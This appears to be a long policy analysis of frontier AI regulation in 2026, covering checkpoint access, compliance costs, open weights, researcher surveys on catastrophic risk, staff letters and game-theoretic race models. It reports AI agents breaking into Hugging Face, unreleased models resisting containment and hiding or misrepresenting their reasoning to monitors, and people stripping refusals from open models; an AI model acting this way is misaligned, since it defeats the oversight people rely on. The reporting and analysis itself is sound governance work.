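Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it engineers. Officials could look for weaknesses in important computer systems and fix them before the public got the finished model. He prefers this to a fixed review at the end, and warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank sympathetic to his essay, contrasts his approach with letting the federal government screen frontier models for up to a month.

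Early access is a good idea because it lets officials start testing while the model is still training. But testing a checkpoint can't reveal abilities that the model gains later, and much of OpenAI's recent progress came from the later stages of training. Officials might find nothing alarming in a model that later becomes dangerous. Zuckerberg's plan also wouldn't let them hold back a finished model that did alarm them. A government could ask for early checkpoints and still test the final version.

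Zuckerberg does not estimate how much a month's delay would hurt a developer. A developer could train its next model while officials examined the finished one, so a one-month review would make each release a month late, but the delays would not add up. The developer would still lose a month of sales, which matters in an industry where he thinks a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He also accepts that taking more time may be safer when American laboratories are further ahead. Meta chose to delay Muse, and although a company that delays voluntarily can choose when the wait is worthwhile, that decision suggests that a month's delay is not always disastrous.

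Zuckerberg accepts some oversight of Meta. The company is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, and he thinks an industry-wide version would help. That is closer to Hassabis's standards body than you would expect from the public quarrel. But Zuckerberg controls Meta, which limits how far its directors can check him.

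### Who can afford the rules?

On 30 November, after Amodei appealed for federal legislation, David Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 training operations. He argued that the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems, since leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many. Richer companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In October, Sacks had said that parts of a draft bill from Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

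His argument rests on fixed costs, which stay roughly the same whatever a company's size. Suppose, for illustration, that audits, reports and the staff to handle them cost every developer $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance. A company with $50 million would spend 10%, which could be its entire profit. The smaller company would also have to hire for roles its larger rivals have already filled. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process.

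Some critics would rely on product liability, because its cost depends on the harm a product does. An opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention it. Liability is easier on a small company that never hurts anyone, but a small company is also the least able to pay for a disaster. Europe's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The European Union also regulates AI models directly, so it has not treated liability as a substitute for regulation.

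The usual reply to the cost objection is to exempt small firms. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill, like its June framework, has both a revenue test of $500 million and a computing threshold. If a developer must exceed both before the duties apply, the $50 million company in the example would pay nothing to comply, however much computing power it uses. A company just above the revenue line would pay about 1% of its revenue. Sacks's comparison of 10^25 with 10^27, at least as EconoTimes reported it, omits the revenue test.

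His argument is stronger where he says "eventually". As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will pass 10^25, and the successful ones will pass $500 million too. Lawmakers could raise both thresholds over time, but they would have to accept some risk, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Amodei himself points out that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a distilled model might stay below a computing threshold while coming close to the abilities of a model far above it.

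Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts guardrails but objects to the dominant American laboratories writing them, so an exemption for small firms wouldn't satisfy him. A firm that is exempt today would have to follow the rules if it grew. In June Gomez also made the complaint a national one, describing the choice before G7 leaders as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom" (Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*). Cohere is Canadian and sells AI that businesses and governments can run on their own systems, so it would gain if the leaders agreed with him.

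### The evidence of regulatory capture

Fortune (2026) reported that in August Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, saying that only Anthropic could easily comply with the strict rules Amodei wants. The sharp rise in Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying in the first half of 2026 fits this charge, but the totals don't show what the companies asked for. In the *Financial Times*'s view, as relayed by 정, they wanted both to prevent excessive regulation and to gain more influence over the rules. The figures also cover only these two companies, so they don't show whether the two outspent their opponents.

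The commercial threat from open-weight models is better evidence of a motive. According to Stokel-Walker, Mozilla reported in September that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Customers who can wait four months may not want to pay more for a closed model. Axios noted that successful open models could also reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins just before their planned share sales. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Stokel-Walker that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious", though she also believes the companies are genuinely worried about safety. The companies may have both motives, and outsiders have no way to measure how much each contributes.

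In September Sacks proposed a test of whether Anthropic and OpenAI were sincere. The two companies set the pace of the frontier, he wrote, so they should slow down without asking for permission or for their preferred regulations in return. If they refused, he said, everyone would know that they had only wanted regulatory capture (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). But a refusal would not prove insincerity, because the two companies have competitors close behind them, and a company that sincerely feared the technology might still refuse to slow down alone.

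Some critics see regulatory capture in rules that are too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft read as though the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Sacks thinks the same draft would damage start-ups. Both could be right, since a rule can burden new companies while barely restraining the leading ones.

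But critics can explain almost anything Anthropic does in this way. According to Axios, in July it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months and let the state sue developers that broke the law, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A critic can call Anthropic's support for the stricter state bill an attempt to burden competitors and its weaker federal draft an attempt to escape regulation, but neither proposal is very good evidence of capture if both strong and weak proposals count.

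An AI regulator would be easier for incumbents to capture if it could turn away a competent newcomer than if it had to approve any developer that passed a published test. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled market entry and fares for American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Congress later abolished the board but kept the safety certification of aircraft, and new airlines entered the market.

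A tester's conflict of interest is a much stronger reason to doubt that a test would detect a dangerous model than the motives of the company that proposed it. Sacks says METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, METR might be too lenient with Anthropic or too harsh on its rivals, even if Amodei proposed it in good faith. Assigning qualified evaluators at random, as Anthropic's framework suggests, would reduce that risk if the pool included evaluators without such ties.

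Supporters of open models have commercial interests too, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips is not the only one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta had not consistently supported openness. When it signed, it had not yet resumed open releases from its new AI laboratory. Zuckerberg announced the resumption two weeks later.

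### Duties that a developer cannot meet after release

LeCun and Li warned during the debate over SB 1047 that small firms and researchers would suffer if large companies stopped publishing weights. Exempting small firms from audits would not prevent this harm. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

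Suppose a law required developers to withdraw a model within a day of learning that it could help people make biological weapons. A closed-model company could comply by shutting off access on its own servers. Meta could take down its download page, but copies would keep running on other people's computers. Meta could therefore be sure of complying only if it never published a model that might need withdrawing.

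The final version of SB 1047 avoided this problem by applying the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled. This limit is fair to developers, who cannot shut down copies outside their control, but it leaves nobody able to stop those copies. It could also reward a company for publishing a model, since doing so would free it from a duty that competitors with closed models still had.

Amodei's approach puts more weight on tests before release, which open-weight models can undergo like any others. But failing the same test may have different consequences. If a test shows that a closed model can provide dangerous information about viruses, its developer can filter the answers, watch for suspicious users and request a retest. An open-weight developer can't rely on these measures, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filters.

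People already remove the refusals that developers train into their models and publish "abliterated" versions, which answer requests that the originals would decline. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable. Supporters say it helps security researchers, but she thinks the potential for misuse outweighs that benefit.

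A sensible tester would therefore judge an open model by what it can do without its refusals, and a closed one by what users can get past its safeguards. Under the same rule, closed companies could then release more capable models than open-weight developers could. This follows from a real difference between the products, though open-weight developers may call it unfair. The gap could narrow if developers found safeguards that survive modification, and Amodei mentions early research on training models in modules as promising.

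The signatories of the July letter reply that closed models are not inherently safe either, because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did come from a closed-model company, OpenAI. But OpenAI could restrict the models behind them, which it could not have done if thousands of other people had held copies.

If open models are about four months behind closed ones, any capability testers find in a closed model today may be available for anyone to download four months from now. Software companies could fix many weaknesses in that time, especially with the engineers Zuckerberg wants to lend the government. But if Amodei is right that preparing a defence against an engineered virus would take years, four months would be far too short.

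## What do AI researchers and company staff think, and why do they differ?

Many researchers with nothing to gain from new rules don't dismiss the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests the warnings are not only a lobbying strategy. In a survey of AI researchers published in September 2026, about half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. But respondents split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster or slower.

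### The surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of a survey that Katja Grace's research project has run since 2016. Her team collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024, and published first a report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and then a fuller analysis by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

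The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same panel every few months, made up of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have records of unusually accurate predictions. It published results from spring 2026 in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The most recent and smallest of the four surveys is a poll by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

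| | When people answered | Whom the organisers asked | How many answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023 | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 were eligible |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers from 2020 to early 2024 | 7,595 started (7.6%); 4,260 usable answers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Its standing panel | Varies by round |
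| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | People who had written or contributed to AI papers | 103 |

Only the Cybernews respondents knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Opinions may have changed since the other three surveys, but the Cybernews sample of 103 people is too small to show by how much. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points.

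### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. A year earlier the average had been 16.2% and the median 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average rose by only two points, and a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10% because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers.

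Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the 18% figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Nobody can calculate such a probability from past cases, and the survey paper warns that even experts may be poor judges of it.

People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. *Scientific American* raised a similar concern about the 2023 round in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had checked for this bias, and Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But the team could only compare some traits, and nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply. About 760 researchers, or 51% of respondents, gave a probability of at least 10%. They make up just under 4% of everyone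 AI Impacts invited. The true share among everyone invited is probably much higher than 4%, but it may not be 51%.

Self-selection can greatly change a survey's average. People who chose to attend a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI answered nearly the same question beforehand, and their average was 50.5%.

#### Three per cent, or half?

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was deliberate malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. The team concluded that the public debate gives extreme risks far more prominence than researchers do.

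The two surveys conflict less than their headline results suggest, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake videos. Many AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt this way. Portfolio reports that 83% of them rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The UCL team also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%, and some of those might belong with the 3%.

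Each team's method suits its interests. AI Impacts studies long-term risk and asks for probabilities of disaster, which makes respondents consider an outcome they may rarely think about. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions hide the variety of researchers' opinions and treat researchers as if they could see the future. This criticism is fair, but the UCL question has the opposite weakness, since knowing a person's greatest worry gives almost no indication of how likely they think their second-greatest is. A government deciding whether to prepare for a rare disaster needs to know both what researchers worry about most and how likely they think that disaster is.

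Researchers can also fear AI and still view it favorably. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 scientists, in which 41% expected both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public who did.

#### Small changes in the question

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave this an even chance by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, researchers gave a median answer of 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it.

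The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what percentage of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first gave this as the probability of rapid progress, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. But an expert who was certain of rapid progress and expected most colleagues to deny it would also have given a low number. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

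In its spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe more narrowly than AI Impacts had, as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10%. The AI Impacts median was also 10%, but its question didn't assume rapid progress and included a loss of control that might kill nobody.

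The experts thought smaller disasters were more likely. They gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

### What do researchers want done?

AI Impacts asked researchers which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of those surveyed, 34% chose faster than now, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current rate. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* shows almost the same split in 2023, but the share who wanted much slower progress has since grown from 5% to 9%.

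In the UCL survey, four in ten rejected the idea that AI should advance as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who rejected it may not all want AI to slow down, since somebody content with the current pace could also object to going as fast as possible. Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop them. None of these results shows that most researchers agree with Amodei on pacing in particular.

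Support for particular safety practices has been much broader. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. On average they agreed with every statement, and 98% supported assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting third parties audit models. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the results reflect the views of people already involved in AI safety and governance rather than the whole field. The survey also came before anyone had to write "third-party audits" into law. The companies' 2026 plans show that people who support audits may disagree about what the auditor should check and who should see the result.

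Researchers' preferences may matter less than what they expect governments to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models came two days after the experts finished, but it didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

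### Why do the experts disagree?

People's fears about the same AI model may depend on whether they think of AI as software or as something closer to an animal. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), identified two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a "controllable tool" and compared it with other software. The other saw it as an "uncontrollable agent", compared future systems with a species, expected them to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution before deployment.

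The first group knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. Better explanations might help, but the survey can't show that learning about the idea makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about it. The unworried group was not indifferent to danger either, since 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

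#### An attempt to settle it by argument

If ignorance explained most of the disagreement, informed people's views should move closer after enough discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024. For weeks, 22 people read and debated each other's arguments. Some were AI experts worried about extinction, and the others were sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

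Neither group changed its views much. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The organisers also asked them to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer was expected to close only about one of the 20 percentage points between the groups. That average weights each possible answer by how likely the participants thought it was, so a clear yes could move the sceptics further. The Hugging Face break-in matches part of what the question describes, but OpenAI could still restrict the models involved.

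The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics then put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics mostly doubted that the most extreme outcomes would happen soon.

With only 22 participants, the numbers deserve little weight. I find it more informative that the participants did not converge, because they had the time and motivation that people arguing about SB 1047 or Amodei's essays usually lack.

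#### Disagreement about speed

Expectations about the speed of AI progress explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the institute's 2026 round, the same experts considered a slower scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, and a faster one, where it matches or surpasses the best people at nearly everything by 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slower scenario and 10% in the faster one. Two researchers could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still disagree about regulation because they expect different kinds.

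Respondents to the Cybernews survey disagreed about what AI can already do and how it will develop. 22% said that artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed, but 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Much of this disagreement may be about what counts as a wide range of tasks. About a quarter thought that AI could already accelerate its own development, while 35% expected this to take between three and 25 years.

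In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

#### Separate research communities

The people who study catastrophic risk and the people who study present harms have been at odds since the early 2020s, and they also rarely work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller traced co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of the collaborations were within either safety or ethics research. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields.

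Researchers in most fields write mainly with close colleagues, so this doesn't show hostility. But it means contact between the two communities depends on a few people. If they stopped working with both, each community might keep refining its own idea of a good AI law without hearing the other's objections.

### "Normal technology" and the policies that follow

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-developed alternative to the idea of accelerating AI progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build useful products, and workers and institutions have to change how they operate. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

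They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by itself, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put many of the defences elsewhere, for instance in email filters. This resembles Andrew Ng's argument about electric motors.

They therefore favour resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm, whatever its source. They want governments to fund research on risks, collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers and strengthen computer security. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing developers or restricting open weights, because such measures concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the few holders fail.

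People who expect AI to speed up its own development think there may be no time for this. If a laboratory's AI went from human-level research to far beyond that level in a year, defenses such as better email filters wouldn't help much. These people want authorities to act before a company finishes training a model or uses it internally, and some want waiting periods or a halt.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe offers less protection against an AI company's use of its own models. Anthropic can use Claude to help build the next Claude without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. But faster research inside a company doesn't immediately give it power over the rest of the world, and their account may still be right about how long that would take. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the "normal" view because researchers mostly worry about how people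 use AI, but what researchers worried about in 2024 is poor evidence about how fast AI will develop.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* with several people behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own research and escapes control. The two sides still disagreed about how likely that was, but both supported transparency, audits and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to be able to follow what the companies were doing. They also agreed that a secret burst of self-improvement inside one company would be bad and that governments should watch for it.

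| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If AI may soon accelerate itself |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, transparency | For | For |
| Audits and government expertise | For | For |
| Stronger computer and biological defences | The main strategy | Useful but too slow alone |
| Limits on open weights | Against | Often for, above some level of danger |
| Licences or a power to stop training | Against | Usually for |
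| Waiting periods or a halt | Little reason for them | For, though supporters differ on which |

Another advantage of the policies in the first two rows is that their reports and audits would help show which side is right. A government that promptly learned what share of a company's research was done by AI could tighten its rules if that share rose quickly, or leave them alone if it didn't.

### What company staff have asked for

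Surveys reach few of the people who build frontier models. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few of them, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or other research organisations. Of 272 specialists in AI risk who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only nine worked at a frontier company. The evidence on staff opinion is mostly letters, resignations and interviews, which come from people who wanted to be heard.

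The largest of these is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which had 1,171 signatories by one count. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so somebody who thought the present pace was fine but wanted the option to slow down later could have signed.

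Many signatories were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei with several of Anthropic's other founders. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Two months later Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic employees who signed, by contrast, were agreeing with their chief executive, which takes less courage and may even have felt expected.

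Their personal comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Nobody has published how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign, so we can't say what percentage of the workforce the 1,171 signatories represent.

#### Resignations and warnings

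Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff softened their language in public. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. Sacks makes nearly the opposite accusation, that the companies exaggerate their fears.

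Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí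 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, disagrees. He called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and said they help laboratories recruit a certain type of person (CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026)). If he is right about recruitment, even a fair survey of company staff would overstate how worried a typical AI expert is, because worried experts would be more likely to work there.

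#### Should the next model be trained at all?

By late November, some employees were worried about the safety of unreleased models as well as the pace. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. They also said some models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

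Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and a third group wanted to stop training new ones. Mills doesn't say how many people held each view. Her sources may also have talked to her because they were losing the argument at work. If so, the most alarmed employees would have been the easiest to find.

Keeping the models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes during a test. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

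#### How much influence do they have?

Leading researchers are scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so employers have good reason to keep them happy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's staff helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

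OpenAI told Curi that what it was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Executives also had political reasons to change course, as public opinion turned against AI and some regulation began to look inevitable. The staff were probably pushing for a change the company already had reasons to make, and their influence would be easier to judge if they had won a concession OpenAI had more reason to resist.

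Researchers' influence also makes the companies harder to negotiate with. Officials complained to Curi that AI companies opposed proposals at one point and supported them at another, and one source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. An executive who signs an agreement with the government or a rival now has to persuade the company's scientists to accept it.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. It may have had good grounds, since a leak about a model with strong hacking abilities could be dangerous. But other employees can't easily tell what OpenAI counts as mishandling, so some who might have warned the public may say nothing.

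## Why is it hard for rival companies to hold back together?

An AI company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to win over its customers, staff and investors. If they all slow down together, none of them falls behind, but each can pull ahead by quietly breaking the agreement. A simple model from game theory shows when companies would give in to that temptation and what could remove it.

### A game with two companies

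Suppose two companies must each choose to pace or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones. The payoffs are in arbitrary units and cover everything the company cares about, including profit and its own survival.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if getting ahead is profitable | 5 | 2 |
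| Race, if shared danger spoils the prize | 3 | 2 |

If getting ahead is profitable, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival paces, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't help, since each company would gain by breaking it.

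Shared danger changes the answer. A company that races alone now gets only 3, because it may suffer from the accident it causes. Its best choice then depends on the chance, p, that its rival will pace:

- Pacing pays 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.
- Racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Pacing is better for a company when 1 + 3p > 2 + p, or p > 1/2, where p is the probability that its rival also paces. Two companies will therefore pace if they trust each other and race if they don't, and in either case neither would gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post.

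In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival paces with probability p, racing has an expected payoff of 2 + 3p and pacing has 1 + 3p, so racing is always better by 1. A penalty on racing greater than 1 therefore makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does, provided the company is certain to be caught. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty must be more than 2.

Companies in a stag hunt mainly need good reason to trust each other, while companies in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheating. Which situation they are in depends on how much of the danger each company expects to bear itself. If an accident would mostly hurt other people, a company could be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger to the world is very large.

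#### A third company

Suppose a third company stays outside the agreement and keeps racing. It takes business from the two that pace, and it may cause the accident they are trying to prevent. If this lowers the payoff each of the two gets from pacing together by x, that payoff becomes 4 − x. For simplicity, the other payoffs stay the same.

In the stag hunt, an outsider that lowers the two companies' payoff from pacing together by 0.5 raises the level of trust they need from one half to two thirds. If this loss, x, is between 1 and 2, racing alone has a higher payoff (3) than pacing together, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would still prefer pacing together to racing together, but they would need a penalty for racing to make them do it. If x is above 2, they are better off when both race, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

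An agreement to hold back can therefore survive if the developers outside it are weak, but not if one of them is strong. Much of the argument over open-weight developers and China is about how strong they are.

### What the race models add

In the game above, companies either race or they don't. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let them choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

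A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a model of an AI race where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Here e is the enmity between teams and μ is how much skill matters in the race. If μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and three choose one third, so adding the third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Less enmity makes everyone safer, and so does a larger μ, because the outcome then depends more on skill than on recklessness.

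Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race in this model more dangerous. Suppose two teams can both see that one leads by an amount Δ. The team behind can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It will therefore hold back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ. To be sure of winning, the leader must keep s no higher than Δ/e, so a team with a small lead can take few precautions. With μ and e equal to 1, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster averages two thirds, compared with one half when nobody knows who is ahead.

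This result is a problem for proposals that companies publish comparable scores such as log-perplexity, because the scores would show a company how close its rivals are. But the teams in the model can't make agreements or check one another's precautions. Embedded evaluators could report whether a company was keeping its promises without revealing how capable its AI systems were, and nothing in the model suggests that this would make things worse.

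#### Five things that make cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield asked how companies could escape such races. They assumed competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, even though customers, courts and regulators already give them some reason to be careful. They identified five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate, each corresponding to a number in the two-company game.

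| Factor | What it changes in the game | What might help in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p, the chance that the rival paces | Embedded evaluators |
| Shared upside | Raises the 4 for pacing together | Joint safety research |
| Low exposure | Raises the 1 for pacing alone | Customers and staff who reward caution |
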